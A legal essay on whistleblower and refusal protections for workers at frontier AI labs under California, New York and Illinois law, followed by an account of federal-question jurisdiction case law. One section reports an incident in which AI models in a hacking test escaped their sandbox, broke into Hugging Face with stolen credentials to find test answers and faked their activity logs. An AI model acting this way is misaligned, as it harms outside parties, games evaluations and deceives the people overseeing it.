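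Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can post a notice at work and make sure new and remote staff receive one, or it can send a written notice each year and have employees acknowledge it.

If she sues, the burden of proof shifts to the lab once she shows that her report was a contributing factor, as it does under section 1102.6. The court can award her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask a California superior court for an injunction while the case continues, and she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether refusing the injunction would deter other covered employees. If the judge grants the injunction, an appeal does not suspend it.

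All of these provisions protect disclosure. Section 1107.1 does not mention refusal, so a safety engineer who silently declines an order has no claim under it. If she tells her manager that she will not continue because the model could help someone build a biological weapon, she has made a disclosure to a person with authority over her, which the section may protect. The lab could reply that it dismissed her for not doing the work, and it would win if it proved that to the required standard.

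### How reporting duties give employees something to refuse

SB 53 helps employees who refuse orders mainly through the duties it places on developers. Labor Code section 1102.5(c) already protects any employee who refuses to take part in violating a state statute, and SB 53 is one. Each new duty therefore makes some previously lawful orders unlawful, and an employee can refuse them whether or not she is a covered employee. The main duties are these:

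- **Framework:** a large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
- **Transparency report:** a developer must publish one when it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.
- **Internal use:** a large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.
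- **Incidents:** a developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- **Truthfulness:** a developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer must not make them about its compliance with its framework either. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

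Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. But California Labor Code section 1102.5(c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation of a statute, even if the employer would face no penalty. An employee at a smaller frontier developer could therefore refuse an order to write a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, because the statement would violate SB 53 even though the law sets no fine for it. An engineer in Texas who was fired for refusing the same order would have no claim under the Texas tort, which covers only refusals to commit acts that carry criminal penalties.

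Connecticut's whistleblower protections took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*. They largely mirror California's but impose no duty on frontier developers to disclose risks publicly, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation*. An employee in Connecticut can report a catastrophic risk but gains none of the new grounds for refusal that California's reporting rules create.

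### Criticisms of SB 53

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch welcome the new rights but argue that the law wrongly places the heaviest responsibility, warning of imminent harm, on employees, who may lose their careers by doing so. A lab must publish an assessment of each model, but until harm has occurred, it need not report the specifics of a risk or update the assessment when it discovers a new one. They also regret that lawmakers cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, because a lab can silence evaluators with a non-disclosure agreement.

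They also doubt that the state has the expertise to act on a warning. They cite a survey of lab employees by AIWI, which Koch founded, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They give no sample size, so the survey is weak evidence about lab staff generally. As a remedy, they propose that the Office of Emergency Services specify in detail what labs must assess. The statute lets the office set up reporting systems and accept equivalent federal rules, but does not clearly let it do this. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour.

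The threshold for catastrophic risk has drawn the most criticism. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths, as well as a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. It also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects employers to litigate each of these qualifications. She adds that the law does not specify back pay or damages and still allows employers to send claims to arbitration.

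The statute requires whistleblowers to have only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, although Luskin writes that they would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material. The threshold applies only to reports of danger. Any employee at a frontier developer, covered or not, can report a suspected violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5(b). The new remedies add to those available under other state laws, and Luskin notes that California's public-policy tort may help employees who cannot meet the new statute's requirements.

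The Institute for Law & AI says one advantage of limiting reports of danger to covered employees is that they are well placed to judge the risk. That is a reasonable argument for excluding sales staff but a poor one for excluding contractors and outside evaluators, who may have run the tests themselves.

### New York, Illinois and the call for tips

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2025 bill had a section against retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such section and creates no private right of action.

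This omission matters less because New York's general statute, Labor Law section 740, already protects both reports and refusals. RAISE imposes duties much like SB 53's. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. From January, an employee or individual contractor in New York can refuse an order that she reasonably believes would break one of these rules. A lab might argue that RAISE's clause denying a private right of action bars her suit, but that argument looks weak because her right to sue would come from section 740, and RAISE expressly preserves rights under existing law.

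RAISE also lets a new state office consider further reporting and publication requirements. If the office adopts any, the list of orders an employee can refuse will grow without new legislation.

On 17 September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. The portal accepts anonymous reports, and her request named no company, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). She cited RAISE, which she can enforce from January, along with the state's data-security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

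Section 740, not the portal, protects employees from dismissal. Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a chance to fix the problem, with exceptions such as imminent and serious danger to the public. Reporting anonymously makes a later lawsuit harder, because she must prove that the employer knew or suspected that she had made the report. New York City's council is considering rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

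The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* copies SB 53's disclosure clause almost word for word but leaves out the provisions on burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees. It also creates no private right of action, so an employee who suffers retaliation will probably have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act, which Public Act 0538 amended to cover reports of AI safety violations.

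The older Illinois Whistleblower Act may protect her better. It covers any employee who reports, in good faith, a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. Illinois, like New York, therefore protects reports of dangers that are lawful. The Act also protects refusals, but only refusals to take part in activities that the employee believes in good faith would break the law.

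Illinois's new whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An Illinois employee who refuses to breach her lab's framework during 2027 will therefore need to identify another law that the breach would violate for her refusal to be protected.

### The Hugging Face incident and enforcement so far

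In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated test environment, reached the internet through OpenAI's research network, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. They had reasoned that the test answers might be there, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

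California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If the legislature agrees, an employee will be able to refuse an order to run a test without such monitoring.

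On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, the first such suit by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's consumer protection law. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, and no retaliation suit under the law's whistleblower sections appears to have become public. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports he has reviewed from covered employees, which should give the first indication of how often they use the law.

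### Six orders

The table assumes that an engineer works for a large frontier developer in the relevant state, that RAISE is in force, and that she can prove she was dismissed for refusing.

| Order | Law it would break | Refusal protected in California? | Refusal protected in New York? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave a critical incident out of a required report | SB 53 or RAISE | Yes, if the event meets the legal definition | Yes, if she reasonably believes it does |
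| Publish a false safety framework | SB 53 or RAISE, and possibly consumer protection law | Yes, if it is materially false | Yes, on reasonable belief |
| Mislead investors | Federal and state securities law | Yes, if the statement is materially false | Yes, on reasonable belief |
| Let an agent enter another company's systems | Federal and state computer-crime law | Yes, if the order is to allow a known intrusion | Yes, on reasonable belief |
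| Break a voluntary commitment | None, unless the commitment is in the published framework | Only if it is in the framework | If it is in the framework, or if breaking it creates a serious public danger |
| Release a model that is dangerous but lawful | None | No | Yes, if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific |

Suppose a lab's models escape a hacking test, as OpenAI's did, and an engineer refuses a manager's order to leave the episode out of a report to the state. In California, her claim under section 1102.5(c) would depend on whether the law required the lab to report the episode. She could argue that it did, because the definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, and Mission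 Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

But she would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state's official has taken the view that it did not in the real case. If the judge agreed with him, her refusal claim would fail, though she might still have a claim under section 1102.5(b) if she had told her manager that the omission would be illegal. In New York, her reasonable belief would protect the refusal itself.

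An order to make a false statement about a lab's framework is the clearest example of an order that SB 53 made unlawful. If a lab has stopped running a test it promised in its framework, an employee can refuse to write that the test still takes place. The lab would most likely argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, for example because the test had only been paused. Consumer protection law may give the employee a second ground for refusing. Bonta's complaint calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

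In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a lab releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks and misdescribes its test results. Under SB 53, the misdescription would now be illegal if it concerned a catastrophic risk. But a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the danger is that a criminal will direct the model step by step, a false statement about it may fall outside SB 53.

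An employee who refuses to mislead investors hardly needs an AI law. Federal securities law forbids materially false statements in the sale of shares, including shares in private companies, so section 1102.5(c) covers a refusal to make one. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that they face both federal scrutiny of what they tell investors about AI and retaliation claims under state law. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not help, because the statute does not count lost equity value as property damage. Following an order to exaggerate a model's safety in both a framework and a share offering would violate both state AI law and federal securities law.

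**The intruding agent.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation, and California has a similar statute. If a manager sees that an AI agent is inside another company's servers and orders an engineer to let it continue, an engineer who refuses has a strong claim in either state. In California she could add the public-policy tort, because the order resembles the one in *Petermann*.

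Her case is harder if the lab orders her to start a test in an environment she knows is insecure. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but failing to prevent a foreseeable intrusion is different from intending one. Section 1102.5(c) would not protect her unless another law forbids the test. In New York she could argue that the test endangered the public, which would be easier if the agent might reach a hospital or a power company than if it might only copy a software firm's data.

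In late September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord committing them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Breaking that commitment does not by itself violate a statute. But if a large developer puts the same commitment in its frontier AI framework, SB 53 and RAISE make it binding, and an employee can refuse to breach it.

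A lab can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Once a lab properly removes a promise from its framework, an employee can no longer rely on that promise when she refuses an order.

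### Dangers that are not illegal

The two states differ most on an order to release a dangerous but lawful model. SB 53 requires developers to describe catastrophic risks but does not forbid them to release a model that poses one. An engineer in California who refuses to help with the release has no claim under section 1102.5(c) unless the release would breach the lab's own framework or some other law. The public-policy tort is also unlikely to help her. She could cite the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the legislature chose to require transparency rather than ban dangerous releases, and a judge would probably not impose a ban.

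In New York, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the release poses a substantial and specific danger to the public to be protected. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who reasonably believes a model poses a grave danger should be protected without having to identify a statutory violation. Legislators cannot list every danger of a new technology in advance, and the people who discover one may be the only ones outside management who know about it.

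That argument is stronger for reports than for refusals, since a protected refusal burdens the lab more. Lab employees also disagree widely about how dangerous their work is. Jacob Coxon told New York City's council that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, KSAT reported. An employee who shares his view could object to almost any work that makes models more capable.

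The word "specific" in New York's statute may limit such claims. The statute probably covers a test result showing that a particular model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, but not a general fear about where the industry is heading. Many cases fall between these two because the harm would be enormous but its likelihood is small or unknown, and the statute does not explain how likely a danger must be to count as substantial.

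Bonta's lawsuit could extend protection to more refusals in California. If the court holds that testing powerful models without adequate safeguards is an unfair business practice or a public nuisance, some orders that now seem only dangerous will turn out to be unlawful, and section 1102.5(c) will protect employees who refuse them. Until a court decides, an engineer who refuses such an order risks losing her job, because her protection depends on a legal theory that OpenAI is contesting.

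## When does a claim created by state law count as a federal question?

An engineer might refuse an order that would require her to break federal law, for example by signing a false statement to a federal agency or letting an AI agent stay inside another company's servers. If her lab fires her and she sues under state law in state court, the lab may cite that federal law to try to remove the case to federal court. The rules on whether it can do so come from Supreme Court cases about railway passes, farm bonds and seized land.

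### "Arising under" federal law

The federal-question statute, 28 U.S.C. 1331, covers civil cases "arising under the Constitution, laws, or treaties of the United States". Because 28 U.S.C. 1441(a) limits removal to cases that the plaintiff could have filed in federal court, a judge deciding whether a removal was proper asks whether section 1331 would have covered the same complaint if the plaintiff had filed it there.

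The difficulty lies in the words "arising under", which appear in both the Constitution and the federal-question statute. Since 1824 the Supreme Court has read the constitutional phrase very broadly, allowing Congress to send to federal court any case in which federal law is an "ingredient". Congress did not give federal courts a general power over federal questions until 1875. The Court has always read that statute more narrowly than the Constitution, although the wording is nearly the same, as Justice Stevens recounted in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Thompson* (1986). The limits on federal-question jurisdiction are therefore mostly statutory, and Congress could relax them.

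The best-known limit on federal-question jurisdiction comes from a dispute over free train travel. In 1871 a railway accident injured a couple named Mottley, and the Louisville & Nashville Railroad settled with them by promising free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the next year the railroad refused to renew theirs, according to Quimbee's *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley*, a summary for law students. The Mottleys sued in federal court to enforce the settlement. They expected the railroad to rely on the 1906 Act, so they argued in their complaint that the Act did not apply to them and would be unconstitutional if it did.

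In *Louisville & Nashville R.R. v. Mottley*, Justice Moody (1908) noted that both sides had argued those two questions before the Supreme Court, but the Court answered neither. It held that the case should never have been in federal court. According to the passage that the University of Wisconsin Law School assigns to its civil procedure students, the Mottleys' allegations showed that a constitutional question would very likely come up, but not that their own claim arose under federal law. Their claim was for breach of contract, and the federal statute was the railroad's excuse for the breach.

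Under the well-pleaded complaint rule, the federal question must appear in the plaintiff's own claim, not in a defence to it. A plaintiff cannot get into federal court by predicting a federal defence, and a defendant cannot remove a case by raising one, even if the defence is the only issue in dispute. The plaintiff also chooses which law to rely on. If she could sue under either a state or a federal statute, she can usually stay in state court by leaving out the federal claim.

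The rule does not stop state courts from deciding federal questions. The Mottleys sued again in Kentucky's courts, and their case returned to the US Supreme Court, which ruled in 1911 that the Act barred their pass.

The Court added a simple test in a case about a pump. American Well Works owned a patent on a popular model, and it sued a competitor, Layne & Bowler, in an Arkansas state court for falsely saying that the pump infringed Layne's patents and for threatening to sue customers. Layne removed the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about patent law, according to Quimbee's *American Well Works Co. v. Layne & Bowler Co*. The argument was reasonable, because a court had to know whether the pump infringed to decide whether the accusation was false.

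In *American Well Works Co. v. Layne & Bowler Co.* (1916), the Supreme Court held that a claim for harming a business with false accusations of patent infringement did not arise under federal patent law. Justice Holmes wrote that a suit "arises under the law that creates the cause of action", and state law created this claim. Justice McKenna dissented because he thought the case did involve the patent laws.

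Courts can still decide most cases with Holmes's test. If a federal statute gives the plaintiff her right to sue, she can file in federal court, and if she files in state court, the defendant can usually remove the case. Judge Henry Friendly later observed that the test works better for including cases than for excluding them. Some claims created by state law also count as federal questions, and the Supreme Court recognised one five years after Holmes wrote.

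### The exception for embedded federal questions

An embedded federal question is an issue of federal law that a court must decide in order to resolve a claim created by state law. The classic example is the Supreme Court's *Smith v. Kansas City Title & Trust Co* (1921). A shareholder sued to stop a trust company from investing in bonds that federal land banks had issued under the Federal Farm Loan Act. Missouri law created his claim, because it required the company to buy only bonds that a valid law authorised. He argued that the Act was unconstitutional, so no valid law authorised these bonds.

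Holmes dissented because, under his test, the suit belonged in state court. The majority held that the suit arose under federal law because the shareholder could win only if an Act of Congress was invalid. It adopted a broad principle that a federal court has jurisdiction if the plaintiff's right to relief "depends upon the construction or application" of federal law.

Applied literally, that principle would move a large share of ordinary state litigation into federal court, and the Court soon declined to go that far. In *Moore v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1934), an injured railway worker sued his employer under a Kentucky statute that prevented an employer from blaming a worker for his own injury if the employer had broken a state or federal safety law. The worker alleged a violation of the federal Safety Appliance Act. He needed federal law much as the shareholder in *Smith* had, but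 the Court held that his suit did not arise under federal law, reasoning that the federal statute touched the employer's duty only "at a single point".

In *Gully v. First National Bank* (1936), Justice Cardozo wanted judges to use common sense to separate controversies in which federal law is basic from those in which it is collateral, but he did not offer a formula for doing so. Almost any claim can be traced back to a federal statute or the Constitution if one goes far enough. Land titles in the western states, for example, derive from federal grants, so a rule that counted every federal ingredient would make every boundary dispute there a federal case.

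### *Merrell Dow* and the missing right of action

*Merrell Dow* made the exception much narrower. Two families sued the drug company in an Ohio state court, alleging that Bendectin, which the mothers had taken during pregnancy, had caused their children's deformities. Five of the six counts in each complaint rested on state law alone. The fourth count alleged that the label lacked adequate warnings, that the drug was therefore "misbranded" under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and that violating the Act created a presumption of negligence.

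The company removed the cases to federal court. The judge relied on *Smith* to keep them there, then dismissed them, ruling that a court in another country would be more convenient. The ruling on jurisdiction had therefore led to the loss of the families' American lawsuit. An appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four that the cases belonged in state court.

Both sides accepted that the Act gives individuals no private right of action. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, wrote that the importance of this fact "cannot be overstated". He reasoned that Congress had decided not to let individuals sue in federal court over misbranding, and that hearing the same accusation there as part of a state tort claim would undermine that decision. He concluded that the missing right of action was "tantamount to" a decision by Congress that the federal issue was not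 substantial enough for federal-question jurisdiction.

The company argued that federal courts were needed to keep the interpretation of the Act uniform. Stevens replied that if state rulings threatened federal drug regulation, the company should argue for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. He added that the Supreme Court could still review a state court's ruling on the federal issue. The company also pointed out that its case raised a new question, whether the Act covered drugs sold abroad. Stevens answered that jurisdiction should not depend on how novel a judge thinks a question is.

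Stevens also disagreed with the appeals court on a smaller point that affects many later disputes. The appeals court had reasoned that a jury could find the company negligent without considering the label. Stevens answered that the misbranding count was a separate claim, and that one sufficiently federal claim can bring related state claims into federal court with it. The rule is different for a single claim supported by more than one theory. In *Christianson v. Colt Industries* (1988), a patent case, the Court held that such a claim arises under federal law only if federal law is essential to every theory.

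Justice Brennan argued in dissent that *Smith* already answered the question, since the fourth count rested only on a violation of federal law. He also attacked the majority's explanation that *Smith* had gone to federal court and *Moore* had not because the federal interest was stronger in *Smith*. He called this kind of test "infinitely malleable" because it gave judges no principle for deciding how strong the interest had to be. He noted that the majority had refused to assess the novelty of federal questions case by case but was willing to assess their importance that way.

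Lower courts disagreed about what the decision required. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held in 1994 that a state claim could arise under federal law only if federal law also gave the plaintiff a private right of action. The Fourth Circuit, in Richmond, held in 1996 that no such right was required.

### *Grable* and the four-part test

The Supreme Court settled that disagreement unanimously in *Grable & Sons Metal Products, Inc. v. Darue Engineering & Manufacturing* (2005). In 1994 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized land in Michigan from Grable, a company that owed federal tax, and sold it to Darue. Grable had received notice of the seizure by certified mail. Five years later it sued Darue in state court to establish that it still owned the land. It argued that the sale was invalid because the federal tax statute required the IRS to deliver the notice in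 person.

Michigan law created the claim, and federal law gave Grable no right to sue Darue. Darue removed the case to federal court anyway, and the judge kept it there. The judge agreed with Grable that the federal statute required personal delivery but ruled for Darue because the IRS had complied closely enough. The Supreme Court reviewed only the question of jurisdiction and held that the removal was proper.

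Justice Souter put the test in a single sentence, which the Court divided into four numbered parts in 2013. A state-law claim arises under federal law if it contains a federal issue that is:

1. Necessarily raised. The plaintiff cannot win the claim without establishing something about federal law. If she could win it on state law alone, the issue fails this part.
2. Actually disputed. The two sides disagree about what the federal law means or how it applies. In a land case of 1912, the Court refused jurisdiction partly because nobody disputed the meaning of the federal statutes behind the title.
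3. Substantial. The answer matters to the federal system as a whole.
4. Fit for a federal court to decide without upsetting the balance between state and federal courts that Congress approved. Judges consider how many similar cases would follow, and whether the subject is one that states usually handle.

All four parts must be satisfied, so a party who opposes federal jurisdiction needs to defeat only one.

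Grable's land claim easily met the test. The company could win only by showing that the notice was defective under the federal statute, and the meaning of that statute seemed to be the only thing in dispute. The government needs clear rules on notice because people will not buy seized property if they cannot be sure of owning it. State title cases rarely involve a contested point of federal law, so Souter expected only a "microscopic effect" on the division of work between state and federal courts.

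Souter still had to address *Merrell Dow*, where the plaintiffs had also lacked a federal right of action. He treated the missing right as relevant to what Congress intended, but not conclusive. He compared it to a missing "welcome mat" rather than a missing "door key", meaning that federal courts can sometimes hear a state-law claim without it.

| | *Merrell Dow* (1986) | *Grable* (2005) |
| --- | --- | --- |
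| State-law claim | Negligence by a drug company | Ownership of land |
| Federal issue | Whether the drug's label broke the federal drug statute | Whether the tax statute required notice in person |
| Nature of the dispute | Mostly about one product and its warnings | Almost entirely about what a statute means |
| Private right of action | None | None against the buyer |
| Government's own stake | Indirect, since no agency's action was in question | Direct, since the IRS had seized and sold the land |
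| Similar cases likely to follow | Potentially an enormous number | Very few |
| Result | No federal jurisdiction, 5–4 | Federal jurisdiction, 9–0 |

The two cases differed mainly in how many similar claims a ruling for jurisdiction would be expected to bring into federal court. State courts commonly treat the violation of a federal statute as negligence, or as evidence of it. If a federal labelling rule with no private right of action could bring a tort claim into federal court, so could any other such rule, and Souter thought it improbable that Congress had wanted that. He compared a right of action to a welcome mat and wrote that in this situation "no welcome mat meant keep out". A missing right of action therefore counts most heavily against jurisdiction when the state claim is a common type.

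Souter presented this as a faithful reading of *Merrell Dow*, though he admitted that some of its broad language supported Grable's position. But the earlier opinion concluded that a complaint like the families' does not arise under federal law when Congress has decided against a private right of action, and it made no exception for rare kinds of case. The Federalist Society's *Grable's Quiet Revolution* seems more accurate in describing the decision as opening a door that *Merrell Dow* had implied was shut or only slightly open. The opening was narrow, though, as the Court's next two decisions on embedded federal questions showed.

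### What makes a federal issue substantial

The first of them came a year later. Joseph McVeigh was injured in an accident in 1997 and later died. A health plan for federal employees paid $157,309 for his medical care. In state court, his estate sued the people it held responsible and settled. The plan's insurer then sued the estate in federal court for the full amount, relying on a contract between the federal government and the insurers' association.

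In *Empire HealthChoice Assurance, Inc. v. McVeigh* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against federal jurisdiction, despite the dispute's many federal connections. Congress had created the insurance programme, a federal agency had negotiated the contract, and any money the insurer recovered would go into a fund at the US Treasury. The federal government also urged the Court to accept jurisdiction.

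Justice Ginsburg called the case "poles apart" from *Grable*, which arose from a federal agency's action rather than a private settlement in state court. *Grable* also raised a nearly pure issue of law, and its answer would govern many other tax sales. The insurer's claim was "fact-bound and situation-specific" because it depended on questions such as whether doctors had charged twice and whether particular treatments were related to the accident. Ginsburg added that Congress could have sent these claims to federal court, and that judges should wait for a clear signal before doing so themselves.

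Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that almost everything about the case was federal. He noted that the programme covered about 8 million people and cost the government about $22 billion a year. He would have based jurisdiction on an older line of cases about federal contracts rather than the *Grable* test. Justice Souter, who had written *Grable*, joined the dissent.

Chief Justice Roberts (2013) explained most fully what "substantial" means in *Gunn v. Minton*. Vernon Minton had developed a computer system for trading securities and leased it to a brokerage more than a year before he applied for a patent. He later sued the Nasdaq stock market and another organisation for infringing the patent, and lost because an inventor may not patent something that was on sale that early. The law makes an exception for experimental use, but his lawyers raised it too late. Minton sued them for malpractice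 in a Texas state court, and lost again because the judge saw almost no evidence that the lease had been an experiment.

On appeal, Minton changed his position and argued that the Texas courts had never had power to hear his case. State courts cannot decide claims "arising under" federal patent law, and the US Supreme Court gives those words the same meaning in the patent statute as in section 1331. If his malpractice claim arose under patent law, the judgment against him was void and he could start again in federal court. The Texas Supreme Court agreed, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

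Minton's claim met the first two parts of the test. To win, he had to show that he would have won the patent case if his lawyers had raised the exception in time, which required applying patent law to the lease. The central dispute was whether the exception covered the lease.

The claim failed on the third part. The Texas court had called the patent issue substantial because Minton's claim depended on it. Roberts answered that this is true of every claim that necessarily raises a disputed federal issue, so on that reading the third part would add nothing to the first two. The issue must matter to the federal system as a whole. In *Grable*, the federal issue affected the government's ability to collect taxes by selling property. In *Smith*, it determined whether the government's bonds were valid. In Minton's case the question was hypothetical, and his patent would remain invalid whatever the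 Texas courts decided.

Roberts also doubted that state rulings of this kind would leave patent law inconsistent, since federal courts need not follow them. If a new patent question comes up often, a federal court will soon decide it in a real patent case, and if it comes up rarely, it probably does not matter much to the federal system. Federal judges know patent law better than state judges, but the risk that a state judge will misunderstand it is not enough to create federal jurisdiction. On the fourth part, Roberts noted that states have a special responsibility for regulating lawyers, and he saw no sign that Congress had meant to take malpractice claims away from state courts.

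Under these decisions, a federal issue is more likely to be substantial if it concerns the validity of a federal statute or a federal agency's action, or if it is a legal question whose answer would control many other cases. It is less likely to be substantial if the parties agree on what the federal law means and disagree only about what happened, or if the ruling would affect only them. The amount of money at stake and the seriousness of the alleged violation make no difference. The *Merrell Dow* plaintiffs alleged that a mislabelled drug had deformed children, but the Supreme Court held that their case did not arise under federal law.

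The test remains current. The law firm Keller Postman's *Brief for Respondents* (2024), filed in a Supreme Court case about when a federal court must send state claims back to state court, restated the four parts as the governing rule. The brief cited *Merrell Dow* for the point that a violation of the federal drug statute is not a substantial issue even when a state claim necessarily raises it.

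### Is the test too unpredictable?

Justice Thomas joined the Court's opinion in *Grable* but wrote separately to argue that its test was unclear. "Jurisdictional rules should be clear", he wrote, and he thought Holmes's rule was clear and already covered the vast majority of federal-question cases. He suspected that identifying the few extra cases was not worth the effort, and said he would consider returning to Holmes's rule if a party asked.

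Others who accept the exception agree that it is hard to apply. In the St. John's Law Review article *No Welcome Mat, No Problem?*, Ryan (2006) welcomed *Grable* as a much-needed clarification of nearly 20 years of muddle, but said that the clarification itself "needs clarification". Even Roberts compared the earlier case law to a canvas that Jackson Pollock had got to first. Eight years after the Court numbered the four parts, Clement, O'Quinn and colleagues (2021) told it in a petition that courts had split over jurisdiction in the same underlying patent dispute. They were advocates who wanted the Court to take their case, but such a split is what one would expect if Brennan's criticism is right.

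Clarity matters more in jurisdictional rules than in most others, because a mistake about jurisdiction can waste an entire lawsuit. In Minton's case, for example, a trial judge decided the claim, and three higher courts then considered whether the judge had the power to decide it.

The argument for a flexible test is that the clear alternatives work badly. Holmes's rule would have kept *Smith* and *Grable* out of the federal trial courts. State judges would then have decided first whether federal bonds were valid and whether the IRS could pass good title to land, subject to federal review only by the Supreme Court. The broad rule in *Smith* is also fairly clear, but it would bring into federal court every state tort claim that depends on a federal safety standard. At oral argument, Grable's lawyer suggested a compromise under which claims without a federal right of action would qualify only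 if they raised constitutional questions. The Supreme Court declined because this would automatically exclude important questions about statutes, including the one in Grable's own case.

Souter also favored keeping the exception because federal judges have more experience with federal law and are more attentive to it, and federal courts are more likely to give uniform answers. Those advantages are worth having when an answer will bind the government or govern many other cases, and no one has found a short rule that picks out only those cases.

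The results are easier to predict than the wording of the test suggests. The Court has called the qualifying cases a "special and small category", and it refused jurisdiction in both *Empire* and *Gunn*. A claim created by state law usually belongs in state court.

The remaining uncertainty is harder on plaintiffs than on defendants. Removal halts the state case at once, so even an improper removal delays the plaintiff. The federal judge can order the defendant to pay the plaintiff's legal costs, but normally only if the defendant had no objectively reasonable basis for removal. A defendant can more easily show that it had such a basis when the test is vague.

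## How have courts ruled when the law the employee would not break was federal?

Since the 1980s, employers have tried to move cases about an employee's refusal to break federal law into federal court, usually by arguing that a judge could not decide the employee's claim without interpreting a federal statute. Some trial judges accepted the argument, but appeals courts have mostly rejected it. The leading decision concerns a company lawyer in Texas.

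### *Willy v. Coastal*

Donald Willy worked from 1981 to 1984 as an in-house environmental lawyer for Coastal, an oil and gas company. Some of what he refused to do resembles the false-statement example. Justice Andell (1997) recounted in *Willy v. Coastal States Management Co* that Willy testified he would not ask a friend at the US Environmental Protection Agency to support a colleague's letter, because the letter contained a lie about the gas a Kansas refinery was using. In 1984 he drafted a report concluding that a Coastal subsidiary, Belcher Oil, could be liable under several federal environmental statutes. His supervisor asked him to delete some of the violations, and he refused. Coastal fired him that October, saying he had lied about a telephone call to a state regulator.

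Willy sued in a Texas court under *Sabine Pilot*, the Texas exception for employees dismissed solely for refusing to perform an illegal act. His complaint named five federal environmental statutes and referred generally to state environmental law. Coastal removed the case to federal court, arguing that the federal statutes were a necessary element of his claim. The federal judge agreed and refused three times to send the case back to state court. He then dismissed the claim because he thought Texas's rules of legal ethics did not let a lawyer bring it.

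In *Willy v. the Coastal Corp*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the case should never have left state court. Judge Garwood (1988) wrote that Willy did not need federal law to win. Willy alleged that he had refused to break state as well as federal law, and Texas law did not require him to prove both, so a jury could have found for him on the state laws alone. Under *Christianson*, which the Supreme Court had decided that year, that alternative was enough to keep the claim out of federal court.

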